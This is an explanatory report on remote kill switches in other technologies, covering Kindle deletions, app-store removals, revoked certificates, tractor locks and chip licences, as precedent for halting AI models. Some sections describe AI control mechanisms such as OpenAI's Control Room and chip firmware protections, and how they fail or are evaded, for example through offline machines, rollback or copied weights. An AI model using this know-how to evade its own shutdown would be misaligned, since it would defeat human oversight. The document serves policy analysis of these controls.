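# Vendor kill switches in other technologies as precedent for disabling AI remotely

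## What is a vendor kill switch, and what does it need to work?

A developer may want to stop an AI model it has already released because the model has turned out to be dangerous or a government has ordered its withdrawal. Its ability to do so depends on who holds the model weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Many developers do not release the weights and instead sell a hosted service, in which the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls and customers reach it over a network. A developer can stop a hosted model by refusing its customers' requests, but this does not stop copies of downloaded weights from running on machines the developer does not control.

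In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The British government rejected calls for its own emergency switch. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC it "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in one place would not prevent someone from hosting it in another. Neither the American bill nor the British objection settles whether a developer can stop a copy it no longer holds.

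A vendor kill switch is any way for a supplier to stop a product or service from working after the customer has it. Other industries have a longer record with them than AI does. A supplier has locked tractors that looters carried off, Amazon has deleted books from its customers' Kindles, and European buyers of the F-35 fighter worry that the United States could disable it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains that a kill switch on a factory floor shuts down a physical machine when something goes wrong. The person who presses it is usually standing nearby. A vendor acts from a distance, and whoever has the product may not want it to stop.

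### Products that stay tied to their maker

A vendor can switch off a product only if it can still reach the product or the product still depends on it. For most goods, a sale used to end both the access and the dependence. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar of the internet, described how this changed in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008). By then, makers of video recorders and phones could use a network to alter products they had already sold. Zittrain called such products "tethered appliances" because they are easy to use, hard to tinker with, and easy for the vendor to change long after the sale. On his account, an owner who has paid in full still has something closer to a rental.

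In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019) extended the idea to all consumer products with embedded software, and warned that automated enforcement by sellers could replace legal process. Perzanowski's definition in Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020) differs in emphasis from Zittrain's. He describes the seller as maintaining the connection by making the item depend on the company for its ordinary use. This matters for kill switches because a maker that can reach a product can order it to stop, but if the product depends on the maker, the maker can disable it without an order by no longer supplying what it needs.

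Makers usually build remote connections into their products to send updates, which often benefit owners, and seldom to switch the products off. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) describes how Tesla sent out a software update that shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by nineteen feet after Consumer Reports criticised it in 2018. Remote connections also help lenders enforce payment. Car lenders fit starter-interrupt devices, which let them immobilise a car remotely within days of a missed payment. Previously, they would have waited for two or more missed payments before sending someone to repossess it. The saving makes some lenders willing to serve riskier borrowers, but the devices have also left parents unable to drive a child to the emergency room, according to reports that Crootof cites.

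A third motive is protection against theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes licences for exported AI chips so that a stolen or diverted chip loses much of its use. Control of repair is almost a by-product, because a maker that lets nobody else alter the software also decides who can fix the device. Zittrain noted that some iPhone updates searched for and erased owners' modifications. Perzanowski proposes, among other remedies, letting customers repair and service their own devices.

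Once a vendor has a remote connection to its customers' devices, outsiders can ask the vendor to use it. In 2006, in a patent dispute between TiVo, which made digital video recorders, and the satellite television company EchoStar, a federal court in Marshall, Texas, ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units that customers already had. EchoStar had thirty days to comply. The order was practicable because the boxes were designed to fetch updates, though EchoStar had not designed them with a patent judgment in mind. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold because of an appeal and EchoStar had not disabled any recorders. The case is therefore good evidence of what courts will ask for, but weaker evidence of what happens when a supplier complies.

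### Five ways to stop a product

The most familiar form is the remote command, an instruction sent over a network for a device to lock, delete or stop. The supplier puts the instruction on its server, and the device works normally until it connects, downloads the instruction and carries it out. EchoStar could have obeyed the Texas court this way, by putting an update on its central server that disabled each recorder when it checked for new features.

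An expiring permission makes stopping the default. The product holds a licence or key that runs out, and it stops working unless the supplier renews it. Microsoft's Zune music player used a simple version of this in the 2000s, when a song sent wirelessly from one owner to another would play three times or for three days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes a chip whose licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing work. After doing that work, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another key.

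Revocation means cancelling a certificate or key so that software relying on it will no longer run. A supplier signs its software with a secret key, and the device checks the signature and the certificate behind it before starting the program. If the supplier cancels the certificate, the device will not run the program after its next check, even though it is still fully installed. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, quoted in Poynter (2009), described a related check on phones, writing that every iPhone routinely checked with Apple whether its owner's purchased apps were still acceptable.

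Withdrawal of support is slower, because the product loses function gradually after the supplier ends the updates, data, parts or repairs it needs. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) looked at 184 connected products and warned that a product without updates may lose its "smart" features, become insecure or stop working altogether. The product pages for 163 of them did not disclose how long support would last. Makers promised "lifetime" support for two products on one page of their websites, but another page gave an end date of 2028 for one and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. FTC staff spent three minutes on each search and did not open linked manuals or contracts, so the study measures what an ordinary shopper would find, not what the makers had committed to on paper.

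The last form of kill switch is ending a hosted service. This requires no change on the customer's side, because the service does not run on the customer's equipment. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes an internal example that OpenAI made public in November 2026, a system called Control Room that governs its research computing. A researcher's job obtains an identification number from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system has ended the job, the engine refuses the request. OpenAI's own figure for the maximum delay between the order to stop and the last possible output is 35 seconds. Customers use its models through separate, more centralised systems, which already had ways to take a model down.

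Suppliers mix these forms. The Revolv hub, a $300 box for controlling lights and locks at home, came with a "lifetime subscription" to updates. Vice's *The Internet of Hackable Things You Don't Own* reports that Nest, a Google-owned company that had acquired the hub's maker, announced in 2016 that it would end support, and that after 15 May the app would not open and the hub would not work. For owners, this end of support had the effect of a remote command.

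### What a supplier needs for the stop to hold

A kill switch works if the supplier can do all five of the following: reach the product, identify the right unit, get the product to accept its order as authentic, prevent the holder from undoing the order, and confirm the result.

Of the things a kill switch needs, reach is the easiest to lose. A legal explainer on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, says that disconnecting a user from a data centre will stop most AI systems, since third-party data centres host nearly all of them, but that a switch in a local device needs some way to be reached from outside. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, so anyone wanting to switch off all AI would have to find it first. A developer trying to disable one model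 has fewer copies to find, but doesn't know where they all are if people have passed the weights to one another.

A supplier that can reach every unit or user must also be able to tell them apart. The Texas court exempted 192,708 recorders, which EchoStar could comply with only if it could distinguish between its boxes. In mid-2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its hosted Claude models. Hosted models are the easiest kind to stop, but Mondaq reports that Anthropic had no means of separating US users from the rest, so it cut off everyone.

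The product must also distinguish genuine orders from forged ones, or anybody could shut it down. Engineers usually solve this with digital signatures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing for AI chips, calls for secure key management and licences that a chip can verify cryptographically. The chip also needs a record of the licences it has already used, so that the holder can't use a genuine one twice.

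That record is one of three protections that *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) lists for keeping a chip's holder from undoing the control. Firmware is the low-level software that operates a chip. Firmware verification makes the chip reject any version that the manufacturer has not approved. Rollback protection makes it reject approved but older versions, which might lack the licence check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps the record of used licences when the power is off and makes it hard for the holder to rewrite. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 chip has all three. Attacks remain possible, according to the paper, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. The expense will deter a small operator more than a state.

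Past software restrictions give some reason to doubt that a kill switch would work. Zittrain judged in 2008 that most software built to restrict its own users had failed, often because skilled users cracked it early or buyers rejected it. His examples were mostly songs and e-books on ordinary computers, whose owners can change any program they run. OpenAI's engineers applied a similar lesson within their company when they put the Control Room check in the inference engines instead of the researchers' code, because that code is scattered and changes often.

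A vendor also needs to confirm that the kill switch worked, because a device that has gone silent may still be running out of contact. This requirement gets too little attention. Products that stay connected to their vendor can report back in detail. TiVo, for example, could calculate that viewers replayed one moment of the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show three times more often than any other in the broadcast. But a record of stopped jobs covers only the jobs that someone registered. For that reason, OpenAI keeps checking for models that run outside Control Room, its system for stopping models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI can search its own data centres but has no comparable right to search a customer's.

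### A machine that is offline for 30 days

Suppose a thief takes a machine and keeps it disconnected from any network for 30 days. The supplier learns of the theft on the first day and sends a lock command, but the command stays on the server and the machine runs for the whole month. The machine will lock if the thief ever reconnects it, so he has every reason to keep it disconnected.

If the same machine has a permission that lasts seven days and was renewed just before the theft, it stops on day 7 without any message from the supplier. But the machine can't detect the difference between a theft and an honest owner working for a month in a valley with no signal, so it also stops on day 7 for that owner, who loses 23 days of use.

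No length of permission serves the supplier well against both theft and lost contact. If the permission lasts *T* days and the machine is out of contact for *D* days, a thief gets at most *T* days of use, while an honest owner loses *D* − *T* days whenever *D* is larger than *T*. A 30-day permission would keep the machine running for an honest owner who is out of contact for up to 30 days, but it would also give a thief a full month of use.

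Some licence designs soften the choice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for licences delivered on physical media and renewals handled by a person, so that an owner with no connection could still obtain one. Somebody then has to check who is asking, and a thief might deceive them. A licence can also expire after a set amount of work instead of a set number of days, as in the chip proposals. It then needs no clock that a holder might set back, and an idle machine uses up none of the licence, though a busy one may run out sooner than the owner expected.

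If a device loses contact with its vendor for 30 days, revocation checks may or may not stop it. The device will keep running if it can rely on the last list of revoked certificates it received, but it will stop if it requires a fresh check. Withdrawal of support has little effect within 30 days unless the product constantly needs new data. A hosted service becomes unavailable immediately to both thieves and legitimate customers.

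Control Room's *T* is 35 seconds, because the system caches authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero. The company also chose to have the engines refuse all requests if Control Room fails, until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and was due to cover the remaining research within days. A false alarm there interrupts the work of OpenAI's own researchers, but a false alarm from a farm equipment supplier could stop a customer's work at harvest. Such a supplier has good reason to choose a much longer *T*, even though this also gives a thief longer to use the equipment.

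## How have app stores used their power to remove apps from phones?

A phone rarely goes 30 days without a connection, so an app store can usually reach it. Apple confirmed in 2008 that it could disable apps on customers' iPhones, and Google announced in July 2026 that it had disabled apps on Android devices. The customer holds the file for an installed app, as with downloaded model weights, but the phone's supplier also controls the operating system, which decides what other programs may run. A developer that releases weights usually has no similar control over the customer's machine.

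### Removal from the store and removal from the phone

When an app leaves a store, nobody new can download it, but the copies already on phones keep working. Google (2024) sets out this rule for Google Play, its Android store, in its agreement with app developers. A developer may withdraw an app at any time, but it stays on users' devices, and people who already had it can reinstall it for free. If the developer withdraws it for a legal reason, such as a claim of copyright infringement, Google stops keeping a copy for reinstallation, but installed copies remain.

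Google needed little more than its system for installing apps remotely to delete apps already installed on early Android phones. Oberheide (2010) explained in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* that orders to install and delete apps travelled over the same encrypted connection to Google's servers. The phone kept this connection open at all times, sent regular signals over it, and reconnected whenever it moved between networks. When an owner tapped "Install", Google's servers sent an installation message over the connection, and the phone then downloaded the app. A removal message worked in much the same way.

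With a blocklist, the phone periodically fetches a list of banned apps from the supplier, then refuses to run them or denies them some function. The supplier doesn't need to know which phones have the apps. Revoking a certificate is less precise, because it stops every app that depends on that certificate. All these methods leave the phone itself usable, unlike the locks that disable a stolen phone.

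### Apple's blocklist in 2008

In August 2008, the security researcher Jonathan Zdziarski found the address of a list of "unauthorized" apps on Apple's servers. He inferred that iPhones checked it occasionally and that Apple could use it to switch off apps people had already paid for. MacRumors' *Apple's Ability to Deactivate Malicious App Store Apps* (2008) reported that the list seemed to hold only a test entry at the time.

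Zdziarski had probably misread the list. Gruber (2008), who writes about Apple, pointed out that the address was in a settings file for Core Location, the software that tells apps where the phone is. A source at Apple told him that the list only stopped an app from using the phone's location, so the app would have kept running. Gruber relied on one unnamed person, but the address's presence in a Core Location file supports the account.

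A few days later, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that Apple did have a broader switch, according to Consumerist's *Jobs Confirms iPhone 'Kill Switch'* (2008). He said Apple needed it in case a program that stole personal data got into the store, and that "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull". NZ Herald noted that it was unclear whether he meant the list Zdziarski had found. His statement is good evidence that Apple had the power, but it doesn't show how it worked.

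Critics doubted that Apple would use the kill switch only against malware. Techdirt's *Is The iPhone App Kill Switch Really Such A Surprise?* (2008) asked whether every platform without such a switch was irresponsible, and attributed the switch to Jobs's wish for full control. Zdziarski thought it would be irresponsible to let a program keep running if it invaded people's privacy. But he also told IT Pro (*iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'*) that if the switch was not an anti-malware tool, its purpose was to kill apps that interfered with Apple's business model. Apple had given some grounds for this suspicion. In March 2008, Macworld reported that digital signatures would let Apple revoke programs that did not meet its standards, which could cover much more than malware.

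### Google's removals in 2010 and 2011

Google first used its removal message in June 2010, against two apps by Jon Oberheide, the researcher who described the mechanism. He wanted to show how an attacker could get an innocent-looking app onto many phones and later send it code to take them over. One of his apps claimed to be a preview of a *Twilight* film. It got about 200 downloads in its first 24 hours, before bad reviews slowed it down. The app contacted a server to fetch new code, but Oberheide never sent it anything harmful.

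Google asked the apps' developer to withdraw them from the store, and he did. Later that day, he saw a message on his own phone that Google had deleted them. Cannings (2010), the head of Android security, wrote in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* that Google had acted under the store's terms of service "to complete the cleanup". A company spokesman said the removal affected several hundred phones, according to Pell (2010), in *Google remotely wipes apps off Android phones*.

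The two apps were a weak case for using an emergency power. Cannings introduced the feature as a defence against malicious apps that posed a threat, but he wrote that these two were not designed for malicious use, could not read private data and were "practically useless". Most people had already uninstalled them. Google may have wanted to test the mechanism where a mistake would do little harm, though Cannings did not say so.

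Oberheide did not mind losing his apps and said he preferred the security gains of remote removal. He worried more about remote installation, because an attacker who could forge Google's messages could put malicious software on a phone. Others disliked both powers. In Stanclift (2010), *Google power over Android*, a thread on a mailing list for university security staff, Randy Marchany of Virginia Tech saw "something sinister" in them and suggested that universities might have to re-evaluate their smartphone plans.

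Google first used its kill switch against real malware nine months later, according to Claburn (2011), in *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch*. On the evening of Tuesday 1 March 2011, Google learned that its store was carrying apps infected with the DroidDream malware. Cannings (2011), in *An Update on Android Market Security*, wrote that Google removed the apps from the store within minutes. By Saturday, Google was also deleting them from phones.

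*DroidDream Malware* (2011), an analysis by the mobile security company Lookout, counted more than 50 infected apps. A Google spokesman told LinuxInsider, for *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*, that about 260,000 people had downloaded one, but he did not know how many had run it. SC Magazine could not get a Google spokesman to give any figure publicly. Because the malware did nothing until the owner opened the app, the 260,000 is best read as an upper estimate of the phones that DroidDream compromised.

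Deleting the apps was not enough to clean phones on which DroidDream had run. Lookout analyzed an infected bowling game and found that it used two known weaknesses in Android to try to gain full control of the phone. If it succeeded, it installed a second program in the part of the storage reserved for the operating system, where it would remain after the game was deleted. The second program had no icon, did not ask for permissions and could download and install any software the attackers chose.

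Google therefore sent affected phones a repair program, the Android Market Security Tool March 2011, which undid the changes without the owner having to do anything. The repair depended on remote installation, the power that had worried Oberheide. Cannings announced the work while it was under way, so his post does not show how many phones Google cleaned. Google did not send the tool to phones that were vulnerable but not yet infected. Version 2.2.2 of Android had fixed the weaknesses, but some owners complained in comments on the post that their phone carriers had never sent them the update.

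In about ten of the 48 comments there, people objected to or questioned Google's power over their phones. Several wanted Google to ask first, and one called the switch "just scary". More complained that Google had let the malware into its store or had reacted too slowly. The removal was therefore not the main grievance even in this group, though people who comment on a security post are not a representative sample of phone owners. Fortune (2011) still called the remote kill switch a controversial tool.

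### Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate in 2019

Apple's Enterprise Developer Program lets a company sign apps for its own employees and distribute them outside the App Store. Facebook used its certificate to give members of the public an app that collected data about them. It paid these users, some as young as 13, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). The news site TechCrunch exposed this in January 2019, and Apple revoked the certificate on 30 January.

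Facebook's internal apps relied on the same certificate, so they stopped working too. Employees could no longer use their apps for transport, ordering lunch or testing unreleased software. Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019) described the testing tools as a key means of checking that Facebook's apps were ready for the iPhone. MobileSyrup (2019) reported that a Facebook vice president told staff to download the public versions of the company's apps instead. Those came through the App Store and did not depend on the certificate.

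Apple revoked Google's certificate in the same week as Facebook's, for similar misuse, and both companies lost about a day, according to TechCrunch's *Everything you need to know about Facebook, Google’s app scandal* (2019). Apple then restored Facebook's certificate.

Apple said in a statement that it revoked the certificate because Facebook had clearly breached its agreement and because Apple wanted to protect users and their data (MacRumors, *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate*, 2019). Facebook's lunch app threatened nobody's data, but it stopped working too because Facebook had signed it with the same certificate as the offending app. The disruption gave Apple strong leverage over a large company. *Apple May Be Facebook's Toughest Regulator* (Vanian, 2019) suggested that Facebook had more to fear from Apple than from the Federal Trade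 Commission. To be able to stop one program without disabling others, a supplier has to issue separate certificates in advance.

### Google's powers in 2026

Android now has a built-in scanner, Google's Play Protect, which checks apps when the owner installs them and scans the phone periodically afterwards, including for apps from outside Google's store. According to Google's help page, Play Protect may warn the owner about a harmful app, disable the app until the owner uninstalls it, or remove it automatically, usually with a notice. The scanner is on by default, but the owner can turn it off.

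In 2026, Google twice used its power to remove apps from phones against residential proxy networks, which sell access to other people's home internet connections so attackers can hide their location. These networks grow partly by paying app developers to include their code. In January, Google acted against the IPIDEA network after identifying more than 600 Android apps with its code, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Google's Play Protect warned phone owners and removed the apps.

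In July, Google took similar action against NetNut, a network of at least 2 million devices by its own estimate. Google (2026) said that Play Protect had disabled apps containing NetNut's code, and that the operation also involved closing accounts and sharing intelligence with other companies. It said these measures together had cut the pool of available devices by millions, but did not separate out the effect of disabling apps. Many of the devices were smart TVs and streaming boxes, some sold with malware already on them, and Play Protect covers only devices that Google has certified. Google also observed after the IPIDEA operation that proxy companies which lost devices bought capacity from their competitors, so disabling apps does not necessarily put these companies out of action.

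Google's contracts allow much more than this. Under the developer agreement, it may remove an app from devices if the app breaks the law or Google's policies, violates a phone maker's terms, or might harm Google's finances or reputation. The terms that users accept also let Google delete purchased apps, books and films from a device when it loses the rights to them, and a customer who gets a refund has no other remedy (Google, 2024).

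Google revised Google Play's user terms in July 2026. Android Authority's *Google Play's new terms reveal something most Android users never know* (2026) describes changes to the wording on background data and subscription charges. The clause on removing harmful apps was still in a copy captured on 11 September by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents.

A US court order has since loosened Google's control over which apps Americans can find, but it has done less to loosen Google's control over installed copies. From 22 July 2026, rival app stores in the United States can list the apps in Google Play. Google tells developers that it will still complete those downloads through Google Play, on the same terms as any other download.

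### Why owners mostly accepted the removals

The removals may have met little resistance because they targeted malware, the companies announced them, and users had agreed to them in the terms. This explanation fits DroidDream well but the other cases less so. Oberheide's apps were harmless, and Apple acted against Facebook over a breach of contract. Even with IPIDEA, some people had knowingly installed apps that promised to pay them for spare bandwidth, though iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that most did not know what their devices were doing.

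Google told owners that it was removing an app, or had already removed it, but did not ask their permission. Jobs confirmed Apple's kill switch only after an outsider had publicly reported what he believed was one. Several people who commented on the DroidDream post were surprised to learn that Google could delete their apps, so they can hardly have knowingly agreed to this when they accepted the terms. Dark Reading later described the clause on removing malware as a legal grey area.

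A simpler explanation is that owners lost very little. Google deleted a fake film preview that most people had already uninstalled, and apps infected with malware, which nobody wanted to keep once they knew. Facebook's staff lost their tools for about a day. Amazon, by contrast, deleted Kindle books that customers had chosen and paid for. Reactions to the removal of malware are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond if a supplier disabled something they valued, as many customers value the AI models they use.

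The makers of an app that users want may also resist its removal. Boomerang, which sells software for parents to supervise their children's phones, says Play Protect wrongly labelled its app as spyware. In *How to turn off Google Play Protect*, Boomerang told customers how to disable the scanner on the child's phone and asked them to complain to Google. This is Boomerang's account, and software that monitors a child's phone does resemble spyware. Still, a mistaken or contested removal gave customers a reason to turn off their protection against other harmful apps.

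One person who commented on Google's 2011 post, soon after the uprising in Egypt, feared that governments would ask Google to delete apps that helped their opponents. Manjoo, quoted in Poynter, had already argued in 2009 that courts could go from ordering EchoStar to disable recorders to ordering Apple or Amazon to disable a book, film or song.

In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, from its store after the Justice Department demanded it. The case shows that a government will press a platform over an app, but not that a platform will delete installed copies on request. *Lessons From San Bernardino and ICEBlock* compares the removal with Apple's earlier refusal to help the FBI break into a dead attacker's iPhone. On the paper's account, Apple could refuse because the FBI was asking it to build something new, whereas it handed over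 data it already had. Apple later made such a break-in impossible on new iPhones so that it no longer had to rely on refusing. By the same reasoning, a company can be sure it won't be forced to use a kill switch only if it doesn't have one.

Google can remotely remove apps from phones, and its developer agreement allows it to do so when a government makes an app illegal.

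## What followed when Amazon deleted books from its customers' Kindles?

In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindle e-readers. The customers had paid for the books, but the company that supplied them did not have the rights. Amazon removed them from fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to settlement papers cited in AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). The deletions led to an apology from Amazon's chief executive, a lawsuit and a promise not to delete books this way again, even though they involved far fewer devices than Google's removal of the DroidDream malware two years later.

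### How the books disappeared

A third party had added the two books to the Kindle store through Amazon's self-service platform. When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed them from the store, deleted the copies on customers' devices and refunded the buyers. Amazon spokesman Drew Herdener gave this account to the Associated Press the next day (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*).

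A shop that has sold an illegal paper edition can stop selling it but can't take back the copies in people's homes. Amazon could delete copies it had sold because Kindles connected to its store over a cellular network called Whispernet. Customers used the network to buy books, and their Kindles also used it to send information to Amazon. According to a manual that Amazon supplied with an early Kindle, this included which page the owner had last read and which items the owner had deleted.

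Two customers later sued, and their complaint in *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2009) quotes an email in which Amazon described the remote command, saying the book would be "automatically removed from the device" when the wireless was activated. One of the plaintiffs, Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old from Michigan, switched on his Kindle on 20 July, about four days after the deletions began. It opened at the page of *1984* where he had stopped reading, and the book disappeared moments later.

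Gawronski had already read about the deletions online. If he had left the wireless connection off, he would probably have kept the book, but he could not have bought others wirelessly. The figure of fewer than 2,000 covers the Kindles from which Amazon deleted books, so it excludes any copies that survived on devices that stayed offline.

### Notes without a book

Gawronski was reading *1984* for an advanced placement course, in which he had to hand in "reflections" on every 100 pages, according to The Independent's *Amazon settles Kindle scrap with student* (2009). He took notes on the Kindle as he read. The notes survived the deletion because the device kept them in a separate file, but they made little sense without the passages they referred to. The complaint gives the example of "remember this paragraph for your thesis", a note that is useless if the reader can't tell which paragraph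 it means.

The complaint says that he had to recreate all of his studies, which may be an exaggeration. According to Kellogg's *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell -- and teen's homework*, he told the Los Angeles Times that he was between a quarter and halfway through the book and that the notes were brainstorming, "nothing super concrete". Still, a refund of the 99 cents he had paid did not replace his work.

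A business that builds software around one AI model could suffer a similar loss if the developer withdrew the model. The business would still have its instructions and tests, but its staff might have to rewrite them for another model.

### The backlash and the apology

Amazon explained the deletions badly. The other plaintiff, Antoine Bruguier of California, received an email at 3:17 p.m. on 16 July confirming a $3.20 refund he had not asked for. More than eight hours later, Amazon told him in a second email that there was "a problem" with the book and that it would disappear from his Kindle. He wrote back that he liked the book and wanted to keep it, and customer service replied that it could offer no further insight or action. Amazon told him the real reason late in the evening of 17 July.

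This is the plaintiffs' account, and no court tested it, but the complaint quotes the emails and gives their times. Italie also found that Amazon had contradicted itself. Customer service had told Kindle owners that publishers could decide to withdraw their books, which implied that this publisher had done so, but Herdener said this was incorrect.

The story drew journalists' attention because one of the deleted books was *1984*, in which the state destroys inconvenient records by dropping them down a "memory hole". David Pogue of the New York Times compared Amazon to a bookseller "sneaking into our homes in the middle of the night" to take back books and leave a cheque. His colleague Stone pointed out in *Amazon Erases Orwell Books From Kindle* that Amazon's terms did not appear to allow the deletions, because they gave customers the right to keep a "permanent copy" of what they bought.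 The same clause described the books as licensed, so Amazon had not promised full ownership, but customers had good reason to think they could keep them.

Amazon did have a defence. MTLR's *Gawronski v. Amazon*, a commentary on a law review's website, noted that Amazon had infringed copyright by selling the books. Buyers could not have relied on the first-sale doctrine, which lets people resell or lend lawful copies they have bought. Some commentators therefore saw remote deletion as a better way to enforce copyright. This is a reasonable argument for removing the books, but not for doing so without a clear explanation.

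On 17 July, Herdener said that Amazon was changing its systems so that it would not remove books from customers' devices "in these circumstances". Six days later, the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised on Amazon's forum for Kindle owners. He called the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles", according to Associated Press' *Amazon.com CEO apologizes for Orwell incident* (2009). Many customers thanked him, although he did not say what Amazon would do differently.

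The deletion command worked as Amazon intended. The company got into trouble because it gave customers poor notice, made their notes useless and took back books that its own terms had led them to believe they could keep. It might have avoided much of the trouble by replacing the illegal copies with a lawful edition. Bruguier asked on 18 July for an edition "that you have the rights to distribute", and Amazon answered with a form letter.

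### The lawsuit and the settlement

Gawronski and Bruguier sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle on 30 July. They accused it of breaching its contract with customers, violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), interfering with their property and breaking Washington's consumer protection law.

Because Amazon had refunded the price, the plaintiffs had to show that they had lost something else. Besides Gawronski's notes, they pointed to the cost of a replacement, since the Kindle edition of *1984* then on sale was $9.99. They also argued that every Kindle was worth less if Amazon could delete its contents. By that argument, Kindle owners across the United States had been harmed even if they had not lost a book, and the plaintiffs sought to represent all of them.

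In early September, Amazon offered the affected customers either new copies of the books with their notes restored, or a gift certificate or cheque for $30. This was close to what Bruguier had requested. Helft (2009), in *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book*, described the offer as an attempt by Amazon to put the incident behind it. The offer also weakened the lawsuit. According to iTWire, the plaintiffs said in the settlement document that they still believed they had a case, but were now less likely to get approval for a class action and had little chance of winning more than Amazon had already offered.

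The two sides filed their settlement on 25 September. Amazon did not admit responsibility, according to iTnews' *Amazon settles Kindle deletions for $170,000*. Amazon agreed to pay $150,000 (the iTnews headline uses Australian dollars) to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the lead firm, KamberEdelson, agreed to give its share to charity. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* wrongly described the money as a payment to the student, and The Independent wrongly reported that all of it would go to charity. The settlement also included the September offer of restored books and notes or $30.

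For other Kindle owners, the important part was Amazon's promise about future deletions. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) reproduced the clause from the court filing. Amazon undertook not to "remotely delete or modify" works on "Devices purchased and being used in the United States", with four exceptions:

- the user consents;
- the user asks for a refund or fails to pay, for example because a card issuer declines the charge;
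- a judicial or regulatory order requires the deletion or change;
- it is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or the network it uses, for example by removing harmful code.

The promise did not cover apps and other software, "transient content such as blogs", or anything the publisher meant to replace with newer versions, according to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009).

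The episode cost Amazon little money. If the owners of all 2,000 Kindles had chosen the $30, the company would have paid them $60,000, on top of the lawyers' fee and the original refunds. eWeek called the controversy a "minor speed bump" and reported that Kindles were still selling well, though Amazon would not release exact figures. Public anger led Amazon to apologize and make a promise within three months, but there is no sign that it drove many customers away.

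### What the promise constrained

Amazon deleted the books in July 2009 because a rights holder complained. Under the settlement, a complaint would no longer be enough, at least for American customers. A court or regulator would have to order the deletion, or the customer would have to agree to it.

The settlement did not require Amazon to give up the ability to delete books. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had wanted any settlement to make Amazon "permanently and irrevocably disable" that ability, and the Free Software Foundation had started a petition for the same thing. EFF also wanted Amazon to remove copy protection, so that readers like Gawronski could back up their books and notes. Manjoo, who had warned that courts might order Amazon to disable books, also wanted it to give up the capability. One of the settlement's exceptions still allowed deletions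 under judicial and regulatory orders. However, without any ability to delete remotely, Amazon could not have removed harmful code from Kindles, as Google did from Android phones.

The promise also applied only to devices "purchased and being used" in the United States, so it did not protect a reader in London. Read literally, it also excluded an American who had moved there with a Kindle bought in the United States.

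It was also unclear who could enforce Amazon's promise. Judge John Coughenour of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the case on 7 October. In his *Order of Dismissal* (2009), he noted that the plaintiffs had never asked the court to certify a class, and found that the settlement did not purport to bind anyone except the named parties. The order did not turn the promise into an injunction. If Amazon broke it, another Kindle owner would probably have to bring a new case and persuade a court that they could rely on an agreement they were not party to.

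eWeek wrote that the settlement established a precedent for the rights of e-reader users. It may have influenced what customers expected, but it set no legal precedent, because the court never decided whether Amazon had been entitled to delete the books.

### Amazon's control over Kindle books since 2009

Neither of two later incidents is good evidence that Amazon broke the promise, though both resemble breaches. In 2012, Amazon closed the account of Linn Nygaard, an IT consultant in Norway. According to Gizmodo, Amazon told her that the account was linked to another it had closed for abuse of its policies, but would not say which account or which policies. The Daily Dot's *Amazon restores Kindle user’s mysteriously-deleted account, still no explanation* reported that Amazon had also wiped her Kindle. But she had contacted Amazon because the Kindle had already broken, so it is unclear what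 the company could have wiped. The promise also did not apply outside the United States, where she lived.

Amazon restored Nygaard's access to her account and books after she went public. Her case is better evidence of control through account closure than of remote deletion. A customer whose account Amazon closes can lose access to a whole library, even if the company never sends a command to delete a book.

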